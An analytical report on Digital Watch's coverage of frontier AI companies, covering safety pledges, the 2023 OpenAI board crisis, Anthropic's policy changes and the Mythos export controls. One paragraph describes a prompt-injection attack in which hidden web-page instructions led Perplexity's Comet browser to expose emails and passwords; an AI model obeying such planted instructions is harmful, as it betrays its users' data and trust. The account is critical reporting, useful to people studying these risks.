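# Digital Watch's coverage of frontier AI companies

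## What is Digital Watch, and how does it produce its news?

Digital Watch (dig.watch) is an online observatory of digital policy. It publishes short news summaries ("updates"), newsletters and reference pages about the internet, artificial intelligence and government rules for both. It belongs to the Geneva Internet Platform (GIP), a Swiss initiative begun in 2014, and the non-profit DiploFoundation (Diplo) operates both. AI companies are one of many subjects it covers. On Digital Watch's home page in June 2026, an item on OpenAI's health features appeared between items on American stablecoin rules and a national bitcoin mining pool in Oman.

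Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These are foundation models, which are large models that learn from broad data and that people can adapt to many uses, from drafting letters to writing software. The American companies that appear repeatedly on Digital Watch are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI that also builds its own models. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen models) and Moonshot AI (the Kimi models). New models come out often. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about new AI models, covered GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and a version of DeepSeek V4 in his July 2026 newsletter alone, and by December both OpenAI and Anthropic had released successors.

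### Who runs it, who pays and who reads it

The Swiss foreign ministry and the Federal Office of Communications started the Geneva Internet Platform (GIP), and both sit on its steering committee with the Republic and State of Geneva, according to the platform's *About GIP*. A month after the GIP opened on 8 April 2014, Jovan Kurbalija, who directs Diplo and heads the GIP, said in geneve-int.ch's *Interview with Jovan Kurbalija, Director of the DiploFoundation* (2014) that the platform was meant to foster discussion of internet governance in a city where many of the relevant international organisations are based. Its founders mainly had small and developing countries in mind, since some of them cannot afford a permanent mission in Geneva. Diplo, which the governments of Malta and Switzerland founded in 2002, was a natural choice to run the platform because its mission, according to Digital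 Watch's profile page *DiploFoundation*, is to give small and developing states more say over their own future.

The GIP launched Digital Watch on 28 September 2015 with the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet and whose local chapters were to supply knowledge of their own countries. In its press release, the Internet Society (2015) counted 42 policy issues on the new site, 158 organisations, 335 treaties and other policy instruments, 291 events, and 28,862 articles and documents that the partners had gathered for data analysis. These contents made it a reference work with live updates attached, and it remains one. On a page with entries up to March 2017, the GIP said that Diplo ran Digital Watch in partnership with the Internet Society, but the site's current About page mentions only the GIP, the Swiss authorities and Diplo.

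Digital Watch's funding is largely public, as far as the site discloses. The site's footer lists the Swiss Confederation and the Republic and Canton of Geneva as supporters of the GIP, and names no company. It is unclear how much of that support reaches the newsroom. DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) covers courses for diplomats, training contracts and several large projects besides Digital Watch, but its accounts give a single figure for income, €3.15 million in 2024, up from €2.86 million in 2023.

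In the same annual report, DiploFoundation writes that the GIP contributes directly to Switzerland's foreign policy goals in the digital sphere, one of which is to keep Geneva at the centre of talks on digital policy. The weekly newsletter accordingly carries a section on the past week in Geneva, and its issue of 19 June 2026 ended by inviting readers to follow the lead-up to the 2027 Geneva AI Summit. Swiss support may well tilt the editors' attention towards summits, treaties and United Nations processes, but it doesn't give them a stake in how OpenAI or Anthropic fares.

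Digital Watch's intended readers are diplomats first, then policymakers, researchers, civil society and business. DiploFoundation counted 798,000 active users of dig.watch in 2024, up from 451,213 in 2023 and 262,238 in 2022. It reports the last year's growth as 57%, but its figures give about 77%. The 57% fits the count for Diplo's main website, which is printed just above with the same caption, so someone probably copied the line. The count doesn't separate officials from people who came from a search engine looking for news about ChatGPT. Diplo says the site's 2023 redesign improved its search engine optimisation, so the second group is probably not small.

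### What happens to a piece of company news

Digital Watch's smallest unit of news is the update, of which it published more than 3,000 in 2024, or about eight a day. A typical example from June 2026 is six short paragraphs long. *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards* reports the release of a new general model, Claude Fable 5, and of Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted and was open only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It explains the main safeguard, which is that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer in place of Fable 5 when classifiers detect certain high-risk requests. It includes Anthropic's figure that this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average, and the company's acknowledgment that the filters sometimes block harmless requests. The update attributes most of these statements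 to Anthropic and cites no outside expert. A closing note headed "Why does it matter?" connects the launch to a question of governance, and the last line invites readers to ask a chatbot further questions.

DW Weekly, the newsletter published every Friday, treats the same material differently. Days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for every customer. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026), issue 267, made this the highlight of the week in a comment of roughly 900 words. The comment repeats details of the launch, some in nearly the same phrases as the update, but uses them to argue that safety cannot rest on company policy alone, that a government should not intervene on vague claims of national security, and that countries which depend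 on American models have discovered a strategic weakness. The rest of the issue consists of brief items on subjects from the G7 to data centre cooling, followed by a calendar and a reading list. The list included a longer analysis of the Fable 5 shutdown, so a reader of Digital Watch could read about the affair in at least three forms within about two weeks.

Each form describes events as they stood when it was published. *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), from the trade-measures database Global Trade Alert, dates the order to 12 June and records that the government lifted it on 30 June, eighteen days later. Issue 267 covers the first seven days, so anyone who finds it later through a search engine has to look elsewhere to learn how the restriction ended.

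Digital Watch's monthly newsletter mostly covers individual companies as part of broader themes. It has run since the observatory began, and its stated aim, according to the Geneva Internet Platform's *Geneva Digital Watch newsletter*, is to analyse the month's most topical issues for practitioners. Ten issues appeared in 2024 in English and French, the French with help from the international organisation of French-speaking countries. According to Digital Watch's issue summaries, the February 2026 issue led with child safety online and included Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over ethical safeguards as one topic among several. The March 2025 issue mentioned OpenAI's image generator because a trend for pictures in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli had overwhelmed the company's servers and started a debate about copyright. A big enough release can receive more attention. For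 April 2026, Digital Watch announced an examination of the questions that the release of Mythos had raised about governing frontier AI.

Two other products, event reports and monthly briefings, touch on companies only in passing. Event reports record who said what at a conference, so a company appears when one of its people speaks. An early example, Digital Watch's *Open forum* (2015), describes a session in which Diplo presented its own platform. The monthly briefings were hour-long sessions in Geneva, with remote participation, on the month's events in internet governance. Digital Watch's About page still lists them for the last Tuesday of each month, but the most recent detail it gives about them dates from 2018, and Digital Watch's 2026 description of its output omits them, so they may have ended in that form. Diplo still briefs diplomats. The GIP held more than 60 briefings and consultations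 in 2024.

### The seven baskets

Behind the news lies a filing system. Digital Watch sorts more than 50 digital policy issues into seven groups, which it calls baskets:

- infrastructure
- cybersecurity
- human rights
- legal
- economic
- development
- sociocultural

The scheme is older than the site and much older than any frontier AI company. Kurbalija drew it up in 1997 and then used it in his book *An Introduction to Internet Governance*, now in its seventh edition. Diplo built its courses on it, and the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development adopted it for a report that mapped public policy issues on the internet. The number of issues has grown from 42 in 2015, and the baskets have been flexible enough to take in new subjects.

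The scheme sorts policy problems, such as cybercrime, freedom of expression and the future of work. It has no basket for companies, and AI cuts across all seven baskets. Diplo acknowledges on the About page that many areas interact with areas in other baskets. The site now partly addresses this with separate sections for technologies (where AI is listed with quantum computing and semiconductors), processes (such as UN negotiations) and policy players. An update about a model release can therefore belong to a technology, a company and one or more policy issues at once, and the choice of basket determines which kind of problem the release appears to be.

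### How an update comes about

Diplo has given more detail about who makes Digital Watch than about how they produce it. According to its About page, Digital Watch has a team of more than 30 digital policy experts from around the world. Some are staff. In 2024, Diplo listed 51 staff and associates across all its activities, including an editor for Digital Watch and several other editors and researchers. Others are Knowledge Fellows, part-time contributors who are each responsible for one or more topics. Diplo counted six fellows that year and named five: a political scientist in Thessaloniki, a law and technology student in Utrecht, a lecturer in Madagascar and two content writers in Serbia.

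The fellows' job has changed over time. In 2016 the GIP put its "assistant curators" through four webinars before it chose who would join. A later but undated call for applicants, Digital Watch's *Opportunity*, asked for five to eight hours of daily curation a week and welcomed everyone from young gamers to retired diplomats, provided they had expertise in at least one area of digital policy. Digital Watch's *Opportunity* (2026) asks for strong expertise and at least eight hours a week, and fellows receive a fee but are not employees. It explains that the requirements are stricter because there is so much AI-generated content, and Diplo wants "more than just someone who can use AI to summarise news". Fellows follow their field, make sure important developments reach the daily updates, keep the reference pages current and judge what is missing. They also get custom-made AI tools.

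The fellows probably could not write all the updates alone. Six people working eight hours a week supply about 2,500 hours a year, which is less than an hour for each of 3,000 updates even if they did nothing else. Either staff must write many of the updates or software must shorten the work, and probably both happen. In the annual report, DiploFoundation mentions further integrating AI into content production and credits "AI-assisted curation" with part of the site's progress in 2024. It does not define the phrase, which could cover anything from a program that flags interesting press releases to one that drafts the whole text for an editor to approve.

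Diplo is much more open about how it produces event reports. Software transcribes and summarises a session as it happens, and people then check the quality. Digital Watch calls this a hybrid of human and AI work and traces its use back to a special session of the UN Security Council and several large conferences of 2023. At eWeek, a UN trade conference, the system helped produce more than 120 session reports in 2024, with searchable transcripts and highlights by speaker. It would be a mistake to assume that the updates are produced the same way. A checker can compare a session summary with the recording, which is the one authoritative source, but a news item about a company may draw on a press release, a court filing and other outlets' reporting, and somebody has to decide which of them to trust.

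Digital Watch appears to have no published policy on how it chooses stories, cites sources, uses AI or corrects errors. Its About page covers none of these, though it sets out the mission, the taxonomy and the licence for reusing its texts. Some in-house guidance evidently exists, since Digital Watch promised new fellows an introduction to its "editorial and curation approach" in its 2026 call. Readers cannot consult that guidance, so they have no general way to tell whether a person or a model drafted an update, or what the editors do when one is wrong. Digital Watch also invites organisations, in its footer, to send in updates about themselves, but doesn't explain how the team handles them.

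Media Bias Fact Check's *Digital Watch*, a July 2026 entry on a site that grades news sources, rates the observatory's factual reporting as high and places it slightly left of centre because of its attention to rights and regulation. The entry gives the observatory credit partly for transparency about its institutional support, mission, taxonomy, team structure and licensing, a list that does not include editorial rules.

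## What did it report about companies' safety promises and the OpenAI board crisis?

Most safety promises by AI companies are voluntary. A company may say it will test its models, let outsiders examine them or hold back a dangerous one, but no law requires it to keep its word. Digital Watch covered such promises closely in 2023, when governments collected them at the kind of meeting its editors know best. Readers of its newsletters will find it harder to follow what happened to the promises afterwards.

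### From the White House to Bletchley Park

In the first week of May 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss the risks of AI. The meeting was the highlight of Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #110* (2023), written by Stephanie Borg Psaila, Diplo's director of digital policy. She thought the White House had decided to trust the companies for now and leave Congress to work out how to hold them responsible. She cited a press call from the day before, in which someone asked senior officials whether they trusted the companies, given Silicon Valley's record with social media. The officials replied that the companies had an important responsibility, and that the government wanted a conversation about how they would fulfil their pledges. Her reading seems fair, since the officials named no consequence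 for breaking a pledge in the reply she quoted.

The White House also announced money for research institutes, guidance on the government's own use of AI, and support for a public red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON, where outsiders would attack popular AI tools to find their weaknesses. Borg Psaila wrote that a government would like such an event because it reduces the number of flaws, opens the software to some public scrutiny, and is "low-hanging fruit" for an administration that prefers to leave companies free to innovate. She thought these steps were clearly not enough. She wrote that the important questions were whether the "guarded trust" was misplaced and whether policymakers had learned from the past.

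She did not say what would settle the question, but later events bear on it. A third-party review found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Delaware Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The White House nevertheless chose self-regulation again. On 30 September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the deadline for hiring the auditors was 31 December. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet that deadline, whereas nobody could have identified a date on which they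 failed to set an example for others, as Harris had asked them to do in 2023.

Digital Watch was much warmer about the next big set of promises. The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in early November 2023, and Digital Watch led that week's newsletter with a "landmark" commitment to test frontier models before their release. The newsletter is most useful where it separates two groups that a hurried reader could easily confuse. Twenty-eight countries and the EU, China among them, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement about the risks of AI. A smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed on the testing plan with ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. (Google and Google DeepMind have the same parent, so the plan covered nine corporate groups.)

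China was missing from the second group, although its representative reportedly attended the summit's second day. Digital Watch called this a mystery and said it had "a theory or 2", but did not say what they were. An explanation would have been more useful to diplomats.

The newsletter overstated what the testing plan would do. It announced that "gone are the days" when AI companies were solely responsible for the safety of their models. It said a new AI Safety Institute in Britain would test models before and after they reached the public, so governments would soon see for themselves whether the next generation was safe enough to release. But the newsletter did not explain what a company had to hand over, what would happen if a model did badly, or whether anyone could stop a release. It also left out that the companies were taking part voluntarily, so a reader could easily have concluded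 that governments had acquired a power over them.

Digital Watch also reported that the countries at the summit would support a scientific report on AI risk led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That project became the International AI Safety Report, and Digital Watch recorded the publication of its second edition in February 2026.

Directly below its summit coverage, Digital Watch ran an item with the opposite message. Andrew Ng, who founded the research team Google Brain, accused large technology companies of exaggerating the risks of AI in the hope of strict regulation that would hold back open-source competitors. Digital Watch supported his claim with a leaked Google document, which had predicted that open-source AI would outcompete both Google and OpenAI, and quoted nobody who disagreed. It kept the two stories separate, although governments at the summit had just treated the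 same warnings as grounds for a testing regime. It could have checked Ng's claim against the list of ten companies, which included Meta and Mistral AI. Both had released models that anyone could download, so the line between "Big Tech" and open source was less clear than his argument required.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI, one of the summit's best-known participants, was unusual in that a non-profit board controlled the business and could dismiss its chief executive without consulting the largest investors. On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the summit, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Metz (2023) described what followed in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in protest. Mira Murati became interim chief executive and tried to rehire Altman, but the board soon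 replaced her. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. On 21 November OpenAI announced a deal in principle to bring Altman back, and on 29 November it confirmed his return.

Digital Watch covered the OpenAI board crisis in fewer than 300 words in DW Weekly #138, dated 27 November. It was the second story, after one on the EU's AI Act, which was in its last weeks of negotiation. France, Germany and Italy wanted to drop the planned tiers of rules for foundation models and rely on "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Under their proposal, developers would have to publish model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, performance and limits. European Parliament officials had walked out of a meeting over the idea, and the European Commission was circulating a compromise with weaker transparency duties and a non-binding code. Digital Watch said critics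 feared the largest models would remain underregulated in Europe.

Leading with the EU's AI law was defensible for a readership of diplomats, because a law for 27 countries outlasts a boardroom dispute. Oddly, the newsletter didn't connect the two stories, though both concerned whether AI companies can regulate themselves. OpenAI's board was a form of self-regulation, meant to keep the company's mission ahead of its profits, and it had lost to the staff and the chief executive within five days. Meanwhile, three governments were asking Europe to trust companies like OpenAI to follow codes of conduct.

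Digital Watch called its recap "the quickest" on the internet. It is mostly accurate, but its speed led to an imprecise claim that Altman "joined Microsoft" after his dismissal. On 21 November, Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands* (2023) reported only an announcement, made the day before, that he would be joining, and treated a return to OpenAI as still possible. OpenAI announced the deal for his return that same day. Digital Watch, writing six days later, could have said that Microsoft had announced the hire but that Altman was returning to OpenAI instead.

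Digital Watch's recap had a more serious omission in its account of the staff letter. It says employees would resign "over the debacle" and follow Altman to Microsoft, whereas Metz reported that they threatened to quit unless the board reinstated him. The recap's next sentence reports his return, but without that condition, readers can't see that the employees had forced the board to bring him back. The recap's figure of approximately 700 signatures out of 750 staff, or about 93%, roughly agrees with Metz's "nearly all" of roughly 770.

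The recap ends with the statement that the board "changed some of its members". Of the three people on the new board, only Adam D'Angelo had served on the old one. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the dismissal and later regretted it, lost his seat. The recap's vagueness is partly excusable because OpenAI confirmed the new board two days after the issue came out, but replacing the board was already part of the deal of 21 November.

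### The Q* explanation

Digital Watch said "the most exciting part" was a Reuters report that Altman lost his job partly because of Q* (pronounced "Q star"), an OpenAI project allegedly powerful enough to threaten humanity. Q* could supposedly solve certain mathematical problems, which some people took as a sign of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI roughly as AI that surpasses people at economically valuable work. Digital Watch wondered whether Q* existed, noted that OpenAI had not commented, and advised readers not to "buy into the hype yet".

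The advice was sensible, but it covered only one of two separate claims in Reuters' report. The first was that OpenAI had built something remarkable, and the second was that this discovery had contributed to the dismissal. Digital Watch qualified the first with "allegedly" and "supposedly" but repeated the second as Reuters had reported it, without raising doubts or offering another explanation. Chatham House had already mentioned personal rivalries, jeopardised share sales and an ideological split over the pace of development as possible causes.

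Later evidence counts against the second claim. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. This isn't conclusive, because OpenAI's new board commissioned the review and released only the summary. But it fits the old board's complaint about candour, which Digital Watch reported in the first line of its recap. The editors would have done better to keep to that explanation and treat both Q*'s capabilities and its role in the dismissal as rumours.

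Digital Watch ended instead on transparency: "We all need to understand who (or what) it is that shapes our future." That point holds despite the doubts about Q*, since the board had dismissed the head of the best-known AI company with hardly any public explanation, but it is rather general. Chatham House, writing for a similar audience, examined OpenAI's structure and said that an idealistic model of governance had come into conflict with the realities of the technology sector and appeared to have lost. It concluded that a very small group of executives, companies and investors controlled the technology while public oversight lagged behind. Digital Watch's closing question, whether we are "mere bystanders", raises a similar concern, but its account never mentions that a non-profit board controlled the business, which would have given the question some substance.

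When Digital Watch returned to the episode in January 2025, it no longer raised the question. *DW Newsletter # 194* is an admiring profile of OpenAI and Altman that credits him with "decisive leadership" and says he "emerged stronger" from the crisis. It says the board dismissed him "abruptly" and reinstated him after internal pushback and public outcry, but it gives no reason for the dismissal. The WilmerHale findings had been public for ten months by then, and a sentence on them would have corrected the impression that #138 had left. A reader who knew the affair only from these two newsletters would have just one explanation for it, which is probably wrong.

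### Superintelligence and the Seoul pledge

The same newsletter linked to a shorter, more critical Digital Watch piece, *OpenAI confident in AGI but faces safety concerns*. The piece reports Altman's statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was turning to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In three paragraphs, it also reports that OpenAI had admitted it had no solution for controlling such systems and had recently disbanded key safety teams, and that former staff were sceptical. These points are relevant and usefully correct the profile above it.

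The update omits two details, which makes it less useful as a record of promises. First, it doesn't say what the safety teams were for. OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it was hiring researchers to work on containing superintelligent AI, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Shifts Attention to Superintelligence in 2025* says the team would reportedly get 20% of the company's computing power. The team lasted less than a year. That public promise and the team's fate tell readers more about OpenAI's priorities than the update's phrase "concerns about its priorities". Second, the update leaves out the date of a forecast. TIME quoted Altman as writing that the first AI agents might join the workforce in 2025, but Digital Watch wrote that this might happen "in the near future", which is too vague to check.

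The most demanding promise of the period came from the second AI summit, which Britain and South Korea held in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists three outcomes, under which each signatory company would broadly say which risks it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. According to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024), sixteen companies also promised, in the most extreme cases, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. One of them was China's Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) records that Chinese officials also attended in person and joined the safety discussions. The Chinese absence that had puzzled Digital Watch at Bletchley had therefore partly ended within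 seven months.

In a list of past summits in its February 2026 monthly issue, Digital Watch (2026) associated Seoul with an "innovation-security balance", after Bletchley's concern with existential risk and before the economic themes of Paris. This suggests that the editors don't associate Seoul with the pledge to stop, though it doesn't show what the site published in May 2024.

That monthly issue gave more space to the newest set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Participating organisations would gather anonymised data on how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and skills, and would improve the testing of models in underrepresented languages and cultures. Digital Watch explained both aims clearly but did not name the participants or say how anyone would check their compliance. The commitments matter to the countries that the Geneva Internet Platform was founded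 to help, but they have little to do with the question raised in Seoul of when a company should stop.

### Anthropic's change of policy

That question came up again within days of the New Delhi summit. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the best-known attempt by a company to bind itself in advance. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy defined levels of AI capability and the protections each level required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level.

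Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026. The company would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026). Anthropic argued that the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and that federal discussions of safety had made little progress. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic said the new version improved transparency and accountability, and the policy does contain sections on regular risk reports and external review. Anthropic had revised the text four more times by 8 July.

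One argument for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But the change fits poorly with the Seoul pledge, which has no exception for a company with rivals close behind. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page lists the Seoul commitments among those related to its work. Digital Watch follows both summits and companies, so it was well placed to point out this tension.

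Digital Watch's newsletters from those weeks focused on a different story about Anthropic. *Weekly #250 AI governance moves South* (2026) had led with the New Delhi summit, but *Weekly #252 When AI ethics collide with national security* (2026), which covers the days from 27 February, led with the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The US military wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic asked for firmer limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by designating the company a supply chain risk and ordering agencies to stop using its systems. In a careful account, Digital Watch explained that such designations normally concern foreign adversaries. It also reported that OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards, and that Altman called the agreement rushed and promised to amend it.

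Neither issue 252 nor the February monthly, which retells the dispute at similar length, mentions that Anthropic had just loosened its main safety promise. Five targeted searches found no other page about the change on dig.watch, though they could have missed an item in issue 251, the newsletter for the week of the change. The two issues that cover Anthropic are one-sided, presenting it only as the company that would not give up its safeguards.

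Others covered the two events together. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* followed its item on the Pentagon dispute with one headed "Anthropic Drops Core Safety Commitment". The comparison is a little unfair, because the center specialises in AI safety, while Digital Watch's newsletter also covered child safety, cyberattacks in the Iran conflict and Google's app store fees. The OECD, an intergovernmental body with broad policy interests, is a closer match. Its AI incident monitor entry, *Anthropic Removes Hard Safety Limits from AI Scaling Policy* (2026), logged the change as a "hazard", its term for an event that could lead to harm but has not yet done so.

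In the February monthly's preview of the 2027 Geneva summit, Digital Watch wrote that discussion of AI risk had moved from the existential fears of 2023 to present problems such as education, disinformation and jobs, with growing concern about monopoly. That view may explain why it gave more space to a dispute over surveillance and weapons than to Anthropic's rules for catastrophic risks. But the change to those rules was relevant to the question Digital Watch raised about the Pentagon story at the end of issue 252, which was who sets the ethical boundaries of AI when national security and corporate governance collide. Anthropic had changed its rules three days before the period that issue covers, and had given competition as a reason.

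## How does it cover model releases, investment and copyright lawsuits?

Most company news on Digital Watch is about routine business rather than safety pledges. Its updates from August and October 2025 cover OpenAI and Google mainly for product launches, data centre projects and share sales. Many of these updates are under 250 words, so their value depends on which facts the writer chose.

### Product launches

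In October 2025 Digital Watch reported on Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a Google DeepMind model that operates software much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking, scrolling and typing. The article explains what the model does, where developers can get it, and that it checks each step for risk and developers can restrict sensitive actions such as payments. Digital Watch also wrote that the model outperforms its rivals on several benchmarks. It named two of the benchmarks but gave no scores, didn't say which rivals it meant or who ran the tests, and didn't attribute the claim to Google. The article's last sentence, on automating complex work "securely and efficiently", reads like promotional copy.

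The update also leaves out a danger that Digital Watch had covered about six weeks earlier, in late August. Researchers at Brave, a browser company, had attacked Comet, a rival browser from the AI start-up Perplexity, by hiding instructions in a web page. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Comet's language model followed the instructions, which could expose emails and saved passwords. Any model that reads web pages and acts on them faces some version of this attack. Readers would have learned more about Google's product from a sentence on this danger than from the names of two benchmarks.

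An update on Genie 3, a DeepMind model that turns a text prompt into a 3D world, is more balanced. In early August, Digital Watch noted that objects stayed in place for only about a minute, that the model could not reproduce real locations accurately, and that only selected academics and creators could try it. The difference probably comes from what Google chose to disclose, because a writer who works mainly from a company's announcement will report about as many limitations as the company does.

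### ChatGPT and a teenager's death

A company's announcement is an especially weak basis for a story when the company is a defendant. In late August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated their son and contributed to his death. OpenAI then announced new protections, and Digital Watch's update spent one sentence on the parents' allegations and six on the company's plans and admissions. OpenAI said it would improve the detection of distress, add parental controls and connect users to local emergency services. It also admitted that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. This was the most important fact in the update, because the people most dependent on a chatbot are likely to talk to it at length.

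Digital Watch added that attorneys general from more than 40 US states had recently warned AI companies about their duty to protect children. But it didn't name the case or the court, or give dates for the new features. It also didn't say what the parents wanted a judge to order, so readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI's plans met the family's demands.

Digital Watch's monthly newsletter filled some of these gaps eight months later, in its April 2026 issue. It named the case, Raine v. OpenAI, and explained the parents' theory that a design meant to keep users engaged had foreseeably turned help with schoolwork into emotional dependence. It listed a wrongful death claim and a request for an order requiring stronger safeguards. The case was then at an early stage in California, with no trial date, and Digital Watch thought it might move towards trial in late 2026 or 2027. The newsletter also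 distinguished the case from the much larger group of lawsuits against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, which are easy to confuse with it. It did not return to the question of whether OpenAI had delivered the protections it announced.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

Digital Watch gave far more room to Claude Mythos Preview, with a feature of well over a thousand words in its April issue. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and decided not to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's figures, Mythos scored 97.6% on the problems of the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. The feature's passages on security are more useful to a policymaker. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask Mythos to look for a serious flaw overnight and have a working attack by morning, and more than 99% of the flaws it had discovered were still unpatched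 when the model was announced.

The feature then discusses Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations access to the model for defensive work. Digital Watch pointed out that Anthropic would be finding flaws, coordinating their disclosure and deciding who could use the tool, all at the same time. It also noted that no law had required the company to notify governments and that no independent technical authority had seen the model beforehand. These are good points, and the October update on Gemini contains nothing comparable.

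The feature also mentions that Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which issue 252 and the February monthly had omitted two months earlier. Digital Watch said Anthropic had dropped its commitment to withhold unsafe models in cases where another laboratory releases a comparable one first. The Star had reported a broader change.

A short item in the same issue reports that a small group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through a contractor's environment just as the limited preview was starting. This was the best available evidence for the feature's argument that restricting access doesn't reliably contain a capability, but the feature cites unnamed "analysts" and "senior policy voices" instead. It also gives August 2026 as the start of binding EU duties for high-risk AI systems. A July amendment postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National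 Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The April issue reports that talks on amending the law had stalled, but the feature gives the date without mentioning them.

When the US government cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Digital Watch took nearly all its facts from Anthropic, and said so. Its account in issue 267 matches the company's statement, which Willison (2026) quoted the next day. Both mention that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. A teaser in the same issue said the shutdown came 72 hours after the launch. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) supports this, dating the release to 9 June and the order to 5:21pm on 12 June.

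Issue 267 is much weaker on what the order was. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that particular exports need a licence. Anthropic had to obtain a licence before transferring the models to any foreign person anywhere. The government can grant a licence, and the department did authorise release to specific trusted partners. Digital Watch mentioned neither the department nor the option of a licence, though a diplomat whose country had lost access would want to know about both.

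The information was available. The Krach Institute, an American centre for technology diplomacy, covered the affair the same week in Tech Diplomacy Now's *Frontier AI Access Restrictions Become a Global Policy Issue* (2026). The digest named the Commerce Department, reported that allied governments were asking how the rules would apply to their citizens, and linked to nine background pieces. One was Bloomberg's publication of the letter on 16 June, three days before issue 267 came out. The digest has hardly any argument of its own, though, so a reader interested in the precedent would have got more from Digital Watch.

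Digital Watch's argument about sovereignty would have been stronger if it had covered the politics of the order. Politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands protested against it, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Issue 267 refers only to governments in general. Martin's Deutsche Welle article *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (2026) called the block a major escalation in the company's showdown with the Trump administration. Digital Watch had led issue 252 with an earlier round of that showdown, but didn't mention it in issue 267. This history matters because users of other American models had less to fear if the order was partly a move against one disfavoured company than if it was the start of a general policy.

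### Valuations and data centres

In early August 2025, under the headline "OpenAI targets $500 billion valuation ahead of potential IPO", Digital Watch reported early discussions about a sale of employees' shares. The headline is firmer than the text, which says the sale "could" value the company at around that sum. The story relies on "a source familiar with the talks", but Digital Watch didn't name the outlet that had presumably spoken to this person, so readers couldn't look up the original report or judge how far to trust it.

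The figures Digital Watch chose all show growth. OpenAI's valuation had been $300 billion earlier in the year, its weekly users had risen from 400 million in February to about 700 million, and its annualised revenue had reached $12 billion. An annualised figure projects a recent rate over a full year, so OpenAI was taking in about $1 billion a month. Digital Watch didn't explain this. It also gave no figure for costs or losses, and without one readers can't tell whether $500 billion was a reasonable price.

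The update gave OpenAI's planned restructuring one sentence, which says the company might replace its "capped-profit model" and so clear the way for a public listing. For a site about governance, this was arguably the main story, because the cap limited investors' returns for the benefit of the non-profit that controlled the company. The update never mentions the non-profit. The April 2026 issue covers the subject much better. It describes the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the non-profit mission and seeks up to $150 billion for the non-profit arm, and it includes OpenAI's reply that Musk objected only after he had a competing company. Digital Watch also considered what a ruling either way would mean for other companies with similar structures.

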